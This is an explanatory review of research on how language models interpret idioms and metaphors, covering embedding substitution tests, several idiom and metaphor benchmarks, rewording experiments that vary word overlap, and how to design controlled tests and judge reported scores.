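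The researchers apply the substitution test to vectors. They replace a compound in a sentence and measure the cosine similarity between the vectors from before and after the replacement. The replacements for "grey matter" include a true synonym ("brain"), a word-by-word synonym ("silvery material"), each component word by itself, and random two-word phrases whose words are about as frequent as the original ones. The English part covers 280 compounds, each in three natural sentences and in short neutral ones such as "This is an eager beaver". About ten people per natural sentence rated how literal the compound was, from 0 (idiomatic) to 5 (literal).

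The main measure, which He and colleagues call affinity, is

affinity = cos(compound, true synonym) − cos(compound, word-by-word synonym)

It should be clearly positive for an idiomatic compound and near zero for a literal one such as "economic aid", because "financial assistance" and "budgetary assistance" both roughly keep its meaning.

Comparing vectors for whole sentences revealed almost nothing. The natural English sentences average 23 words, so the two versions of a sentence share over 91% of their words, and the similarity stayed high even with random substitutes. Longer sentences tended to have higher similarity. The researchers therefore also compared vectors for the phrase alone, averaging the vectors its words had in the sentence. The table gives these similarities to "grey matter" for three models. Word2Vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence, whereas BERT and Llama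 2 adjust it to the context.

| Substitute for "grey matter" | Word2Vec | BERT | Llama 2 (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| brain | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| silvery material | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Random phrases | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Affinity | −0.31 | −0.23 | 0.12 |

In Word2Vec, as expected of a word matcher, "silvery material" is closer to "grey matter" than a random phrase is, and "brain" is much further away. BERT also rates "silvery material" far closer than "brain", but random phrases score just as well, so the meanings of "silvery" and "material" cannot explain this. Without the random phrases, the result would have looked like an effect of word similarity. The number of words does not fully explain it either, because BERT also rated "hard worker", which has two words, lower (0.78) than "restless rodent" (0.86) and random phrases (0.92) as a substitute for "eager beaver".

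Llama 2 gets "grey matter" right. To compare models whose similarities are all high, He and colleagues rescale each value so that a random phrase scores 0 and an identical one scores 1:

scaled similarity = (cos(compound, substitute) − cos(compound, random)) / (1 − cos(compound, random))

In the table, Llama 2's scaled similarity is about 0.41 for "brain" and 0.03 for "silvery material", which is close to the ideal pattern.

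Over the whole English set, though, affinity was higher for more literal compounds, when it should have been lower. The rank correlation in natural sentences was between 0.51 and 0.58 for seven of the eight models and 0.17 for Llama 2. BERT's highest affinities were for "video game" and "parking lot", and its highest-ranked idiomatic compound, "box office", came 53rd. The pattern remained when the researchers removed compounds that shared a word with their true synonym.

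He and colleagues conclude that the models build a compound's vector from its parts even when the compound is idiomatic. The evidence is good for the older models and weaker for Llama 2, the most recent one in the phrase comparison. Some of the random phrases are also poor controls because they are related to the compound. The one for "front man", for example, is "battlefront serviceman". As with the Figurative-NLI pairs, a model can still answer correctly when the vectors are close.

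### Searching for the same meaning in other words

For a search engine, however, the vectors determine the result. In *IdioLink*, Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search can match a phrase like "break the ice" to a text about easing tension and skip texts about actual ice.

The dataset covers 107 idioms that people use both literally and figuratively. For each idiom, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 100 short texts on ten topics, from politics to food. Of these, 40 use the phrase literally and 20 use it figuratively. Another 20 copy the figurative texts but replace the idiom with an explanation, and the last 20 express the same idea without copying those texts. A different model wrote the queries, half literal and half figurative. A literal query should retrieve the 40 literal texts, and a figurative query should retrieve the other 60. People checked a sample in full and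 reviewed the texts that an automatic check had flagged.

R-precision is the share of relevant texts among the first 40 or 60 results, depending on the query. nDCG@10 covers only the first ten results and gives more weight to those ranked higher. Both scores range from 0 to 100 here.

| Method | R-precision | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25), whole query | 36.0 | 59.1 |
| Word matching (BM25), idiom only | 49.2 | 49.9 |
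| Best of 24 models, vector of the whole query | 37.5 | 58.9 |
| Best of 24 models, any method without extra training | 59.1 | 78.5 |
| Best of five models after training on other idioms | 60.7 | 85.5 |

BM25 is a standard search formula that counts shared words and ignores their meaning. None of the 24 models beat it on the first ten results when they used ordinary vectors for the whole query. Most models improved a lot when the researchers took the query's vector only from the idiom's words as they appeared in the sentence. Adding an instruction to look for the same meaning helped further.

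Even the best scores don't show that a model connected an idiom with its paraphrase. A program could find every text containing the phrase, 40 literal and 20 figurative, and list them in random order. Two thirds of its results would be relevant to a literal query and one third to a figurative one. Its average R-precision would be 50, almost exactly what BM25 scored with the idiom alone. If the program could also tell the two uses apart and list texts with the right use first, but never found a paraphrase, it would score 100 on literal queries and 33 on figurative ones. The average, 67, is higher than any model's R-precision. The program would also get a perfect nDCG@10, because the 20 figurative texts are enough to fill the first ten places.

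The high scores may therefore come from distinguishing literal uses from figurative ones, which is worth measuring but is a different ability from matching an idiom to its paraphrase. To measure that matching, a tester should count how many of the 40 texts without the idiom each figurative query retrieves.

### The same phrase in literal and figurative sentences

*Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) introduces DICE, a dataset whose only task is to tell an idiom's literal use from its figurative use. Mi et al. built it because the literal uses in earlier datasets often had a different form, as in "The bucket was kicked by him" or "He kicked the tin bucket angrily". A model could learn that an altered idiom is literal and ignore the rest of the sentence.

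DICE keeps the idiom's form the same in literal and figurative sentences. "Against the grain" appears in a sentence about sanding wood and in another about a woman who gave in out of duty. GPT-4 wrote three literal sentences for each of 783 idioms, and four annotators trained in linguistics rejected any in which the figurative meaning was still possible. This left 1,033 literal sentences for 402 idioms, which the researchers matched with the same number of figurative sentences per idiom from existing collections. Some idioms had no usable literal sentence, such as "set eyes on", whose usual meaning the annotators thought impossible to override. Another dataset built this way would probably lose about half its idioms too.

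The sentences still differ in length and source. The literal ones average 15.4 words and come from GPT-4, while the figurative ones average 28.1 words and come from ordinary texts. A classifier trained on DICE could learn to rely on length or style, and a run with the idiom masked would show how well these cues predict the label.

Mi and colleagues had models label each use of an idiom as literal or figurative. Besides accuracy, they counted the idioms for which a model got every literal sentence right, those for which it got every figurative sentence right, and those for which it got every sentence right. They call the last measure strict consistency, and it extends pair accuracy to sets of two to six sentences. The table gives percentages averaged over three wordings of the prompt.

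| Model | Accuracy | All literal uses right | All figurative uses right | Strict consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.5 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 71.1 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.5 | 44.4 | 82.6 | 32.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.6 | 24.5 | 93.2 | 21.8 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 50.4 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 0.6 |

The results in the lower rows look like recall, since Flan-T5-Large called nearly everything figurative and Llama 2 usually did. The two strongest models had no such bias and handled literal and figurative uses about equally well.

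The drop from accuracy to strict consistency is weak evidence that models rely on shallow rules, though Mi and colleagues take it as a sign of this. DICE has about five sentences per idiom on average. Llama 3.1 classified 88.5% of sentences correctly, and if its errors were scattered at random, it would get every sentence right for about 53% of idioms. It actually did so for 60%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives about 42%, compared with an actual 49%. Both models were therefore somewhat more consistent than random errors would make them. The separate scores for literal and figurative uses are better evidence, because a model that relies on recall will do much worse on one of them.

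With the most common idioms, models generally did better on literal uses and worse on figurative ones. This also does not fit a simple account of recall. If models just repeated stock meanings, they should do worst on literal uses of these idioms, because their stock meanings appear most often in training data. The researchers suggest that the training data may have included common phrases in both senses, but they did not test this.

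Like Katz's ratings, DICE tests whether a model detects figurative use, not whether it knows what the phrase means.

### Testing recall by supplying the definition

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) presents MIDI, a dataset that covers both parts because the model has to choose a meaning. It contains 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, including Chinese, Russian, Yoruba and Minangkabau, but not English. Native speakers wrote a figurative sentence for each idiom and a literal one for about 80% of them. They also revised short dialogues drafted by GPT-5.

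Every question has four options: the correct figurative meaning, the correct literal meaning, and a wrong version of each. The researchers posed each question in three ways. In the definition test, the model gets no context and must pick the figurative meaning. In the main test, it reads a sentence or dialogue and picks the meaning the phrase has there. In the third test, it also gets the idiom's definition in English, but only for figurative contexts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

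| Model | Definition, no context | Figurative context | Literal context | Figurative context, definition supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.0 | 96.4 | 50.8 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.3 | 90.9 | 53.2 | 96.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.9 | 84.7 | 52.1 | 93.9 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 55.4 | 50.8 | 64.4 | 80.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, comes close to the recall pattern. It showed knowledge of almost every idiom and was right in almost every figurative context, but it was wrong in about half of the literal ones. A model that always gave the figurative meaning would have got every literal item wrong, so context did affect many of Gemini's answers.

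Unclear questions do not explain the gap. Native speakers of nine of the languages answered a tenth of the items and scored 97% on the figurative ones and 89% on the literal ones. Gemini scored 95% and 59% on the same items. Some of the literal options fit their sentences badly because the researchers wrote them for the dialogues, but the human participants had the same options.

Almheiri and colleagues also showed models both correct meanings of an idiom with no context. Gemini chose the figurative one 90% of the time, GPT-5.2 77% and Mixtral 49%. They argue that a strong figurative preference makes literal uses harder to recognise. Preferring the figurative meaning is sensible without context, and is a fault only if the model keeps to it when the context is literal. Mixtral, which showed no preference, was not better at idioms overall, since it scored 14 points higher than Gemini on literal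 contexts but 46 points lower on figurative ones.

The definition test is easier than it looks because its question specifies the figurative meaning. A model that can spot the two literal options can rule them out and score 50% by guessing between the other two. Mixtral's 55.4% may reflect little more than this strategy.

Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-HALLU*, used a harder test of recall, from meaning to phrase. They gave models a meaning in Persian and asked for an idiom or proverb that expresses it. They also made up 200 false idioms, some by replacing a key word in a real idiom with a related word. A model that accepts such a phrase as genuine either has not stored the exact wording or does not rely on it. Most of the six models had trouble telling real expressions from convincing fakes, although GPT-4.1 did relatively well.

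When a model is given the idiom's definition, it can pick the right option without using the context, because the definition is close to a translation of that option. Gemini's 98.0% on this test is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, which is what Almheiri and colleagues say the test measures. Supplying the definition does show how much missing knowledge lowers scores. In the 12 languages and dialects with the least digital text, Gemma scored 76.4% in figurative contexts without the definition and 91.2% with it.

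The researchers also looked for recall and reasoning inside two small models. They computed a direction in each model's internal activity that separated prompts calling for recall from prompts calling for reasoning, then pushed the activity one way or the other. Pushing in either direction raised accuracy by less than one point on average. They take this as a sign that the two abilities are intertwined, but gains this small could be mostly noise, especially since they picked the best layer for each language and task after seeing the results.

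The third test would be much more informative if it also supplied the definition in literal contexts. The tester would tell the model that "up in the air" means "undecided", show it the sentence about the kite at noon, and ask what the phrase means there. Copying the definition would then give the wrong answer, and not knowing the idiom could no longer explain a mistake. A model that chooses "high in the sky" for the kite and "undecided" for the date of the kite festival must be using more than the definition and the word "kite".

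## Rewording sentences to remove shared words

A rewording test changes the words around a figurative expression but keeps the right answer the same. For example, the premise "The tax cut will fertilize the economy" shares five words with the true hypothesis "The tax cut will help the economy". A tester can rewrite the premise as "Lower taxes are going to fertilize business across the country", which shares only "the". A model that interprets "fertilize" correctly should get both versions right. If accuracy falls over many such items, the model may have been relying on the shared words.

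### What has to stay the same

That conclusion holds only if the rewording changed nothing else that matters, above all the right answer. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) accepted a paraphrase only if it kept the same right answer, did not contradict the rest of the item, and still fit the situation described. The meaning could shift slightly. For example, in an item about a smiling man at a supermarket checkout, "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon". But in an item where two men with skateboards were adjusting their wheels, the researchers rejected a version in which the men re-waxed their boards.

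In a metaphor test, the new sentence must also be as figurative as the old one. Otherwise the tester removes the metaphor along with the shared words and cannot tell which change affected the score. The two sentences should be about the same length and use similarly familiar words.

A tester needs to reword true and false hypotheses to the same extent. Janeiro and colleagues raised accuracy on science questions by rewording only the right answers, and lowered it by rewording only the wrong ones. A tester who reworded the true hypotheses more heavily than the false ones could see a similar change in accuracy that had nothing to do with shared words.

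Rewording may also lower a model's score because the model saw the published wording in training. To check for this, a tester can make the same change in both sentences, such as replacing "tax cut" with "tax reduction" in the premise and the hypothesis. This changes the wording but keeps the overlap the same, so a fall in accuracy must have a cause other than reduced overlap.

Rewording can change a model's answers without changing its accuracy much. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) used a program to reword ordinary NLI items and had people check the results. RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 82.6%, but the model changed its answer on 8% of the items. GPT-3 changed its answer on 10%. Changes from wrong to right offset most of the changes from right to wrong, so a tester should count both. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3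 also changed their answers more often, by about four to five percentage points, when both sentences in an item were reworded.

### Five datasets in literal wording

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri reworded the metaphors in five NLI datasets and tested seven open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Gemma 3. They used five prompts. Two asked for "entailment" or "other" and two asked for "yes" or "no", with one of each pair including two examples and the other none. The fifth told the model that it was an expert linguist, defined the task and gave two examples. The researchers call the fifth a chain-of-thought prompt, but they limited replies to five tokens, so the models had no room to write out their reasoning. This prompt gave the best average scores, and the results below are from it unless stated otherwise.

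The researchers produced the new sentences by asking Command R+, a language model from Cohere, for a literal paraphrase of each sentence containing a metaphor, with the same meaning. Command R+ saw neither the other sentence in the pair nor the correct answer, and the prompt did not ask it to avoid shared words. The researchers kept the original answer key. They inspected some of the resulting errors by hand but did not check the full set of paraphrases.

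They measured overlap using the Levenshtein distance between premise and hypothesis. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B, the model with the best average score. The number of answers that went from wrong to right can be calculated from the other published figures.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points | Rise in distance | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
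| IMPLI | 95.04% | 87.57% | 7.5 | 22.8 | 77 | about 27 |
| Figurative-NLI | 95.43% | 88.58% | 6.9 | 18.2 | 57 | 15 |
| Fig-QA | 85.24% | 80.57% | 4.7 | 9.0 | 193 | 91 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.47% | 88.63% | 1.8 | 7.0 | 35 | 24 |
| FLUTE | 87.50% | 86.69% | 0.8 | 13.6 | 13 | 11 |

The drops on IMPLI and Figurative-NLI are reliable. With the other four prompts, they were 7.2 to 7.8 points and 5.9 to 6.2 points, respectively. Fig-QA's drop depends more on the prompt and was only 0.4 points with one of them. FLUTE's drop is two items out of 248, or about 0.8 points, which is within its margin of error of about four points. On Meta4XNLI, a split as uneven as 35 to 24 would occur about one time in five if changes in either direction were equally likely.

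Qwen2.5-72B answered only one of the two versions correctly for 10% to 16% of the items, depending on the dataset. On the literal reasoning problems that Srikanth and colleagues had people reword, RoBERTa was right on one wording and wrong on another 8% to 14% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B is a much stronger model, so the comparison is loose, but any rewording can be expected to change some answers. However, on three of the datasets, far more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and this imbalance needs explaining.

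### Natural sentences

Four of the datasets consist largely of sentences that people or models wrote or edited for a figurative-language test. The fifth, Meta4XNLI (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2024), draws on two general NLI collections. The premises came from existing texts, and crowd workers had written three hypotheses for each, one per label. A linguist then marked the pairs in which a reader must understand a metaphor to find the right label. Of the 9,990 pairs, 1,247 were marked this way, and another 1,735 contained a metaphor that did not affect the answer.

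One premise is "You are very outgoing and open with the fans." It entails "You have a really good relationship with the fans" and contradicts "You ignore your fans". The linguist marked both pairs as depending on the metaphor "open", but "outgoing" already makes it unlikely that the person ignores anyone. Natural sentences often repeat a point like this, so a model can use the literal part instead of the metaphor.

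People also find it hard to decide which metaphors matter. A second annotator labelled 1,000 pairs, and chance-corrected agreement was 0.64. Both annotators worked on the Spanish text, and the researchers transferred the marks to the English version. About 7% of the metaphorical words in the Spanish sentences had no metaphorical counterpart in English.

The rewording experiment used 598 English pairs, almost exactly a fifth of all the pairs that contain a metaphor. The dataset's creators set aside a fifth for testing, so the 598 may be that test set and may include many pairs in which the metaphor makes no difference. Anyone who reuses them should check for such pairs.

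Two more factors help explain how a model can score 90% on this dataset when the premises and hypotheses share so few words. The experiment merged "false" and "neither" into one label, so a program that always answered "not entailed" would probably score about 66%, compared with about 50% on Figurative-NLI. Crowd workers also wrote the hypotheses to fit assigned labels, as they did for MultiNLI, where a classifier could often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Testing the model without the premises would show how much this helps.

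### Does overlap matter more than metaphor?

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that surface features such as lexical overlap and sentence length influence performance more than metaphorical content does. Most scores fell when literal paraphrases replaced the metaphors, though they should have risen if metaphor were the main obstacle. The loss of overlap seems to have outweighed any benefit from removing the metaphor.

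The table partly supports this. The two largest drops occurred with the two largest rises in distance. Dividing the distances by the average number of tokens leaves the five rises in the same order. After rewording, Figurative-NLI had about the same distance as the original FLUTE (roughly 24 characters), and their scores were close (88.6% and 87.5%).

However, five datasets are too few to establish a relationship. The rank correlation between drop and rise is 0.7, and two random orderings would agree at least that well about 12% of the time. Distance also predicts the scores themselves poorly. The reworded versions of IMPLI, FLUTE and Fig-QA have distances between 35 and 37, yet their scores range from 80.6% to 87.6%. Meta4XNLI has a much greater distance and still scores higher than any of them.

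The evidence on length is weaker still. FLUTE's sentences grew the most, by 1.2 tokens on average, yet its score fell the least. Meta4XNLI has the longest sentences. Length may matter a little within a single dataset. On Fig-QA, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.15 between the length of the figurative phrase and a correct answer, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

The smaller models provide the best evidence that metaphor matters. On Fig-QA, the four models with eight billion parameters or fewer all improved after rewording, by 1.5 to 7.3 points, while the three larger ones got worse. All seven were given the same paraphrases, with the same loss of overlap. The small models probably could not interpret many of Fig-QA's unusual comparisons, and Command R+ had already interpreted them in its paraphrases. The larger models could probably interpret more of the originals,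 so the rewording affected them mostly through the change in wording.

Rakshit and Flanigan (2023), in *Does the “Most Sinfully Decadent Cake Ever” Taste Good?*, also found that models answered yes/no questions about figurative passages more accurately when a model first rewrote the passages literally. This result need not contradict the NLI experiment, because removing a metaphor can raise word overlap in one dataset and lower it in another. For example, a literal version of the passage about the cake might well say that it tasted very good, which would bring the passage closer to the wording of the question.

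Even if losing shared words caused all of the drop, it could have done so in two ways. A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will do worse on entailed pairs when those words are removed, but better on non-entailed pairs. If shared words only make two sentences easier to compare, removing them should lower accuracy on both kinds of pair. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri do not report accuracy by label, but two of their examples favour the second explanation.

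In one case, from IMPLI, the premise "And they felt it rising, rising" does not entail the hypothesis "And they felt the carpet rising, rising". Qwen2.5-72B rejected the hypothesis at first, but accepted it when the premise became "They experienced the sensation of something increasing in height." In the other case, the premise had "blunder" in place of "splendor", and the model correctly rejected the hypothesis "Came the Spring with all its splendor". It accepted the hypothesis after Command R+ reworded it as "The season of Spring arrived with its full beauty." In both cases the model answered "entailed" only after most of the shared words were gone, which is the opposite of what the overlap rule predicts.

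### Paraphrases that spoil the item

Another fault in the sentence about something "increasing in height" is that Command R+ seems to have paraphrased "rising" literally, which made the premise fit the carpet better than before. Paraphrasing a metaphor requires interpreting it, so some errors in such a test may come from the model that wrote the paraphrases.

In one Meta4XNLI item, the paraphrase changed "She was Channel's muse for seven years" to "She worked as a model for Channel for seven years." Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered that the hypothesis "She was Chanel's muse" no longer follows, but this was marked wrong under the old answer key. A Fig-QA paraphrase changed "Her mind is a steel trap" to "Her mind is very sharp and she has an excellent memory." The researchers list this paraphrase because "sharp" is itself a metaphor. The paraphrase also weakens the inference, since the hypothesis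 requires her to remember "everything, no matter how insignificant", and someone with an excellent memory need not do that.

A fairly small number of spoiled items could produce the whole drop. Suppose that a share *e* of the paraphrases reverses the right answer while the key stays the same, and that the model remains as accurate as before, at *a*, when judged by the true answers. Its measured accuracy is then

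a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

which is lower than *a* by e(2a − 1). To lose 7.5 points on IMPLI from a starting accuracy of 0.95, *e* would have to be about 8%. The figures for Figurative-NLI and Fig-QA are similar, at about 7.5% and 6.6%.

Error rates of that size are plausible when no person checks the paraphrases. Verma and colleagues had crowd workers reject paraphrases that were ungrammatical or had a different meaning, which removed 45% of the candidates. Even so, 4% of the remaining items had a new right answer. Command R+ produces better text than their 2023 program, but figurative sentences are harder to paraphrase than most of the sentences in their study.

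The measured effect of rewording also depends partly on which model does it. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri had Mistral 7B reword the datasets too, but dropped its versions after two models scored about three points lower on them than on Command R+'s. A quick way to find items spoiled by rewording is to have people read those on which several strong models agree with one another but not with the answer key.

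### A design that separates the two

The literal paraphrases changed both figurativeness and word overlap at the same time. A better test would vary them independently, using four premises for each pair of hypotheses. For example, the true hypothesis could be "The tax cut will help the economy" and the false one "The tax cut will hurt the economy".

| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
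| Figurative | The tax cut will fertilize the economy. | Lower taxes are going to fertilize business across the country. |
| Literal | The tax cut will benefit the economy. | Lower taxes are going to benefit business across the country. |

Within each column only the verb changes, so overlap is equal. Within each row the verb stays the same and the other words change. Suppose, with invented figures, that removing the shared words lowers a model's score from 95% to 88% on the figurative row and from 96% to 89% on the literal row. Removing them then lowers the score by seven points with or without a metaphor, and the metaphor lowers it by one. If the score instead fell from 95% to 80% on the figurative row and from 96% to 94% on the literal row, the shared words would have been helping mainly with the metaphors.

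People should write the new sentences, or at least check every one. Srikanth and colleagues showed their writers a running Jaccard score, which encouraged them to move away from the original wording. Their paraphrases differed from the originals more than machine paraphrases did, and RoBERTa was less consistent on them on three of four datasets. One researcher then checked all the paraphrases in context. On a sample of 100, that researcher and three other people had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81.

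Overlap varies from item to item even within a column, so the analysis should use single items instead of dataset averages. If *p* is the probability that the model answers an item correctly, a suitable regression is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁·overlap + b₂·length + b₃·figurative + b₄·(overlap × figurative) + b₅·entailed + b₆·(overlap × entailed)

"Figurative" and "entailed" are coded as 1 or 0. Overlap can be Jaccard similarity or negative Levenshtein distance divided by length, so that a higher value always means more overlap. The coefficient b₄ shows whether shared words help more when the premise is figurative. A clearly positive b₆ would point to the overlap rule, because shared words would then help more on entailed pairs than on the others. The model also needs a term for each original item, since versions of the same item are not independent.

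A researcher who claims that overlap matters more than metaphor has to choose how large a change in overlap to compare with the presence of a metaphor. The typical difference in overlap between the two columns is a reasonable choice. The test also needs enough items. With 1,000 items, the margin of error for the difference between two versions is about two percentage points if answers change on about 10% of the items.

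No published study appears to have done all this. The closest, *LMs stand their Ground* (Wicke, 2023), tested eight older models on 1,438 Fig-QA items. It examined whether correct answers were related to properties of the verb: its length, how common it is, how early people learn it, and how far its meaning involves the human body. Only the last was, and its highest correlation was 0.073, which accounts for about half a percent of the variation. The analysis did not measure word overlap or include literal versions of the sentences.

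## Deciding what a score shows

Few published tests vary wording and figurativeness separately, so a reader usually has to judge a score by the other figures reported with it. Suppose a developer announces a score of 91% on a metaphor test, close to the human score of 94%. Each of the 600 items shows a sentence with a marked word and two candidate substitutes. Half of the items form 150 pairs like the two sentences about Mark's ladder. In one sentence of each pair, the word is figurative and the wrong candidate ("steps" in the ladder example) is closer to it in meaning than the right one ("hierarchy"). In the other, the word is literal and the closer candidate is right. In the remaining 300 items, the word is figurative and the closer candidate is right.

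| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the first candidate | 52% |
| Always choosing the candidate closer in meaning | 75% |
| Model, candidates only | 54% |
| Model, marked word and candidates, no sentence | 74% |
| Model, complete items | 91% (546 of 600) |
| Model, shortcut-breaking items | 72% (108 of 150) |
| Model, shortcut-breaking items with the marked word blanked out | 60% (90 of 150) |
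| Model, pairs with both answers right | 70% (105 of 150) |
| People, complete items | 94% |
| People, shortcut-breaking items | 90% |

### Working through the figures

Guessing would score 50% here and always choosing the first candidate would score 52%, so 91% is far above both. A reader should look up both figures, because the two can differ widely on other tests, such as MUNCH.

The model scored 74% when it saw only the marked word and the candidates, so it could have earned most of the announced score without reading a sentence. It may still have used the sentences when it had them, and its accuracy on the shortcut-breaking items would show whether it did.

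It got 108 of those 150 items right, or 72%. For a share *p* of *n* items, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here runs from 65% to 79%. A model that always followed the similarity rule would score 0, and one that guessed would score about 50%, so neither explains the result. The interval for the overall score is narrower, from 89% to 93%, but three quarters of the items behind it favour the shortcut. Both intervals allow only for luck in which items the designers happened to write. They don't cover errors in the answer key or the effect of a different prompt.

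Some of the 108 right answers may not have required the metaphor, because the model got 90 of the 150 items right with the marked word blanked out. It answered 30 items correctly only when it saw the word, and 12 only when it didn't. Accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the word, with an interval from 4 to 20, so the figurative word helped, though perhaps only a little.

The model's pair accuracy was 70%, compared with 0% for the similarity rule and 25% for guessing. Both sentences in a pair have the same marked word and candidates, so the model must often have responded to the rest of the sentence.

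People scored 90% on the shortcut-breaking items, so the model's deficit there is 18 points, not the 3 points in the announcement. To interpret a human score, readers also need to know how many people answered, how expert they were, and whether they had the same items and instructions as the model. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring. A long test may therefore understate what people can do. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) set a good example for human testing in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave 25 language models and 313 people the same questions about "if" sentences in four languages, with at least 76 people per language. They excluded anyone who got fewer than six of nine simple check questions right.

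The last thing to check is whether the items were in the model's training data. In the example, the items went online in 2024, the model dates from 2026, and the developer doesn't report checking for them. The most convincing check would be to write new items to the same design after the model's training cutoff. If accuracy on new shortcut-breaking items were 55% instead of 72%, and people found them no harder than the old ones, memorization would be a likely explanation for the drop.

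At most, these figures show that the model often used the surrounding sentence to choose the right substitute over a wrong one that was closer in meaning. It did so less reliably than people, and earlier exposure to the items may have helped. The figures don't support the announcement's suggestion that the model interprets metaphors almost as well as people do.

### Word knowledge as part of understanding

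A critic could object to treating the 74% as a warning sign. Knowing that "ladder" can mean a hierarchy is part of knowing English, and people seem to retrieve such dictionary senses from memory too.

Bowdle and Gentner (2005), in *The Career of Metaphor*, describe how this could happen. Someone who first hears "An obsession is a tumor" has to compare the two and find the structure they share. If people go on to call doubts and grudges tumors in the same sense, the word acquires a second, more abstract meaning that later readers can simply retrieve. "Blueprint" already has such a meaning, anything that provides a plan, but "glacier" does not, so a reader of "Science is a glacier" must still compare science with a slow mass of ice.

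In one of Bowdle and Gentner's experiments, 32 students pressed a key as soon as they understood a statement. They took 2.1 seconds on average for conventional metaphors such as "A soldier is a pawn" and 2.3 seconds for the same statements as similes ("A soldier is like a pawn"). Novel statements took longer, and metaphors were slower than similes, at 3.2 seconds compared with 2.9. Bowdle and Gentner argue that readers take "is" as a cue to look for a stored category, which a novel metaphor lacks, and "is like" as a cue to make a comparison. Other psychologists dispute this and attribute such differences to how apt a metaphor is, not how conventional it is.

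Language models show a faint parallel in their internal activity. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports that metaphors changed the pattern of activity across the layers of GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. The effect was about half as large for the mostly conventional metaphors in the VU Amsterdam corpus as for vivid ones written for the experiment. The corpus sentences were also less tightly controlled, which could by itself have weakened the effect.

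The objection becomes harder to dismiss with Kintsch (2000), in *Metaphor comprehension*, who derived the meanings of metaphors from word vectors. In his vectors, "lawyer" and "shark" are unrelated, with a cosine of −0.01. Averaging the two for "My lawyer is a shark" gives a poor result, closer to sharks and fish than to viciousness. Kintsch's method instead takes the 500 words closest to "shark" and picks out the five most closely related to "lawyer". The meaning of the sentence is then

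M = (lawyer + shark + n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄ + n₅) / 7

where n₁ to n₅ are the vectors of those five words. This vector lies much closer to "viciousness" than the one for "lawyer" does, and picks up only a little of the fish.

Kintsch tried the method on seven more metaphors and compared each result with one word that fitted the intended meaning and one that did not. In six cases, the result was closer to the fitting word. For "My surgeon is a butcher", the cosine with "axe" rose from 0.05 for "surgeon" alone to 0.42, while the cosine with "scalpel" fell from 0.29 to 0.10. The method failed on "Her marriage is an icebox", probably because the texts used to build the vectors contained little about iceboxes and nothing that linked marriage with cold. Seven metaphors are a small test, and the results depend on the choice of 500 neighbours. With 100, "shark" had no effect on "lawyer", and with 1,500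 the result was too close to the literal meaning of "shark" as a fish.

A method can therefore use word vectors without taking a shortcut. The similarity rule gives the same answer in every sentence, whereas in Kintsch's method the associations that count depend on the subject. Two examples from Bowdle and Gentner would distinguish the methods. "A child is a snowflake" means that each child is unique, and "Youth is a snowflake" means that youth soon passes. A rule that uses only "snowflake" must give both sentences the same meaning. Kintsch's method could give them different meanings, though he did not try it on this pair.

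The critic is right about familiar uses. A model that retrieves "hierarchy" for Mark's career does what a fluent reader probably does, and a tester has no reason to mark it down. But its answer is little evidence of how it would handle a metaphor for which it has no stored sense, so a claim that a model can interpret metaphors in general has to rest on novel ones. Kintsch allows that some metaphors, especially literary ones, may need more deliberate analysis than his method provides. Conventional metaphors are still useful in pairs like the ladder sentences, which test whether a model retrieves the sense that fits the context.

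### Novel metaphors from Serbian poetry

A metaphor that is new to a group of students may not be new to a model trained on much of the internet. In *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, Nicholas Ichien, Dušan Stamenković and Keith Holyoak tried to deal with this by taking 55 metaphors from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Serbian poems, putting them into the form "X is Y", and having them translated into English. One is "A cemetery is a sad theatre."

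They then looked for signs that GPT-4 had been trained on the metaphors. It recognised a research paper that discussed some of them but could not quote any. Given a list of the 65 source poems in Serbian, it listed 14 as poems it could analyse, but when the researchers gave it those poems with the relevant lines missing, it could not restore any of them. They also searched the web and found the English wording of 19 of the 55 metaphors on pages from before 2022. Each check is incomplete, since a model may have learned from a text it can't recite, but together they are much better than comparing dates.

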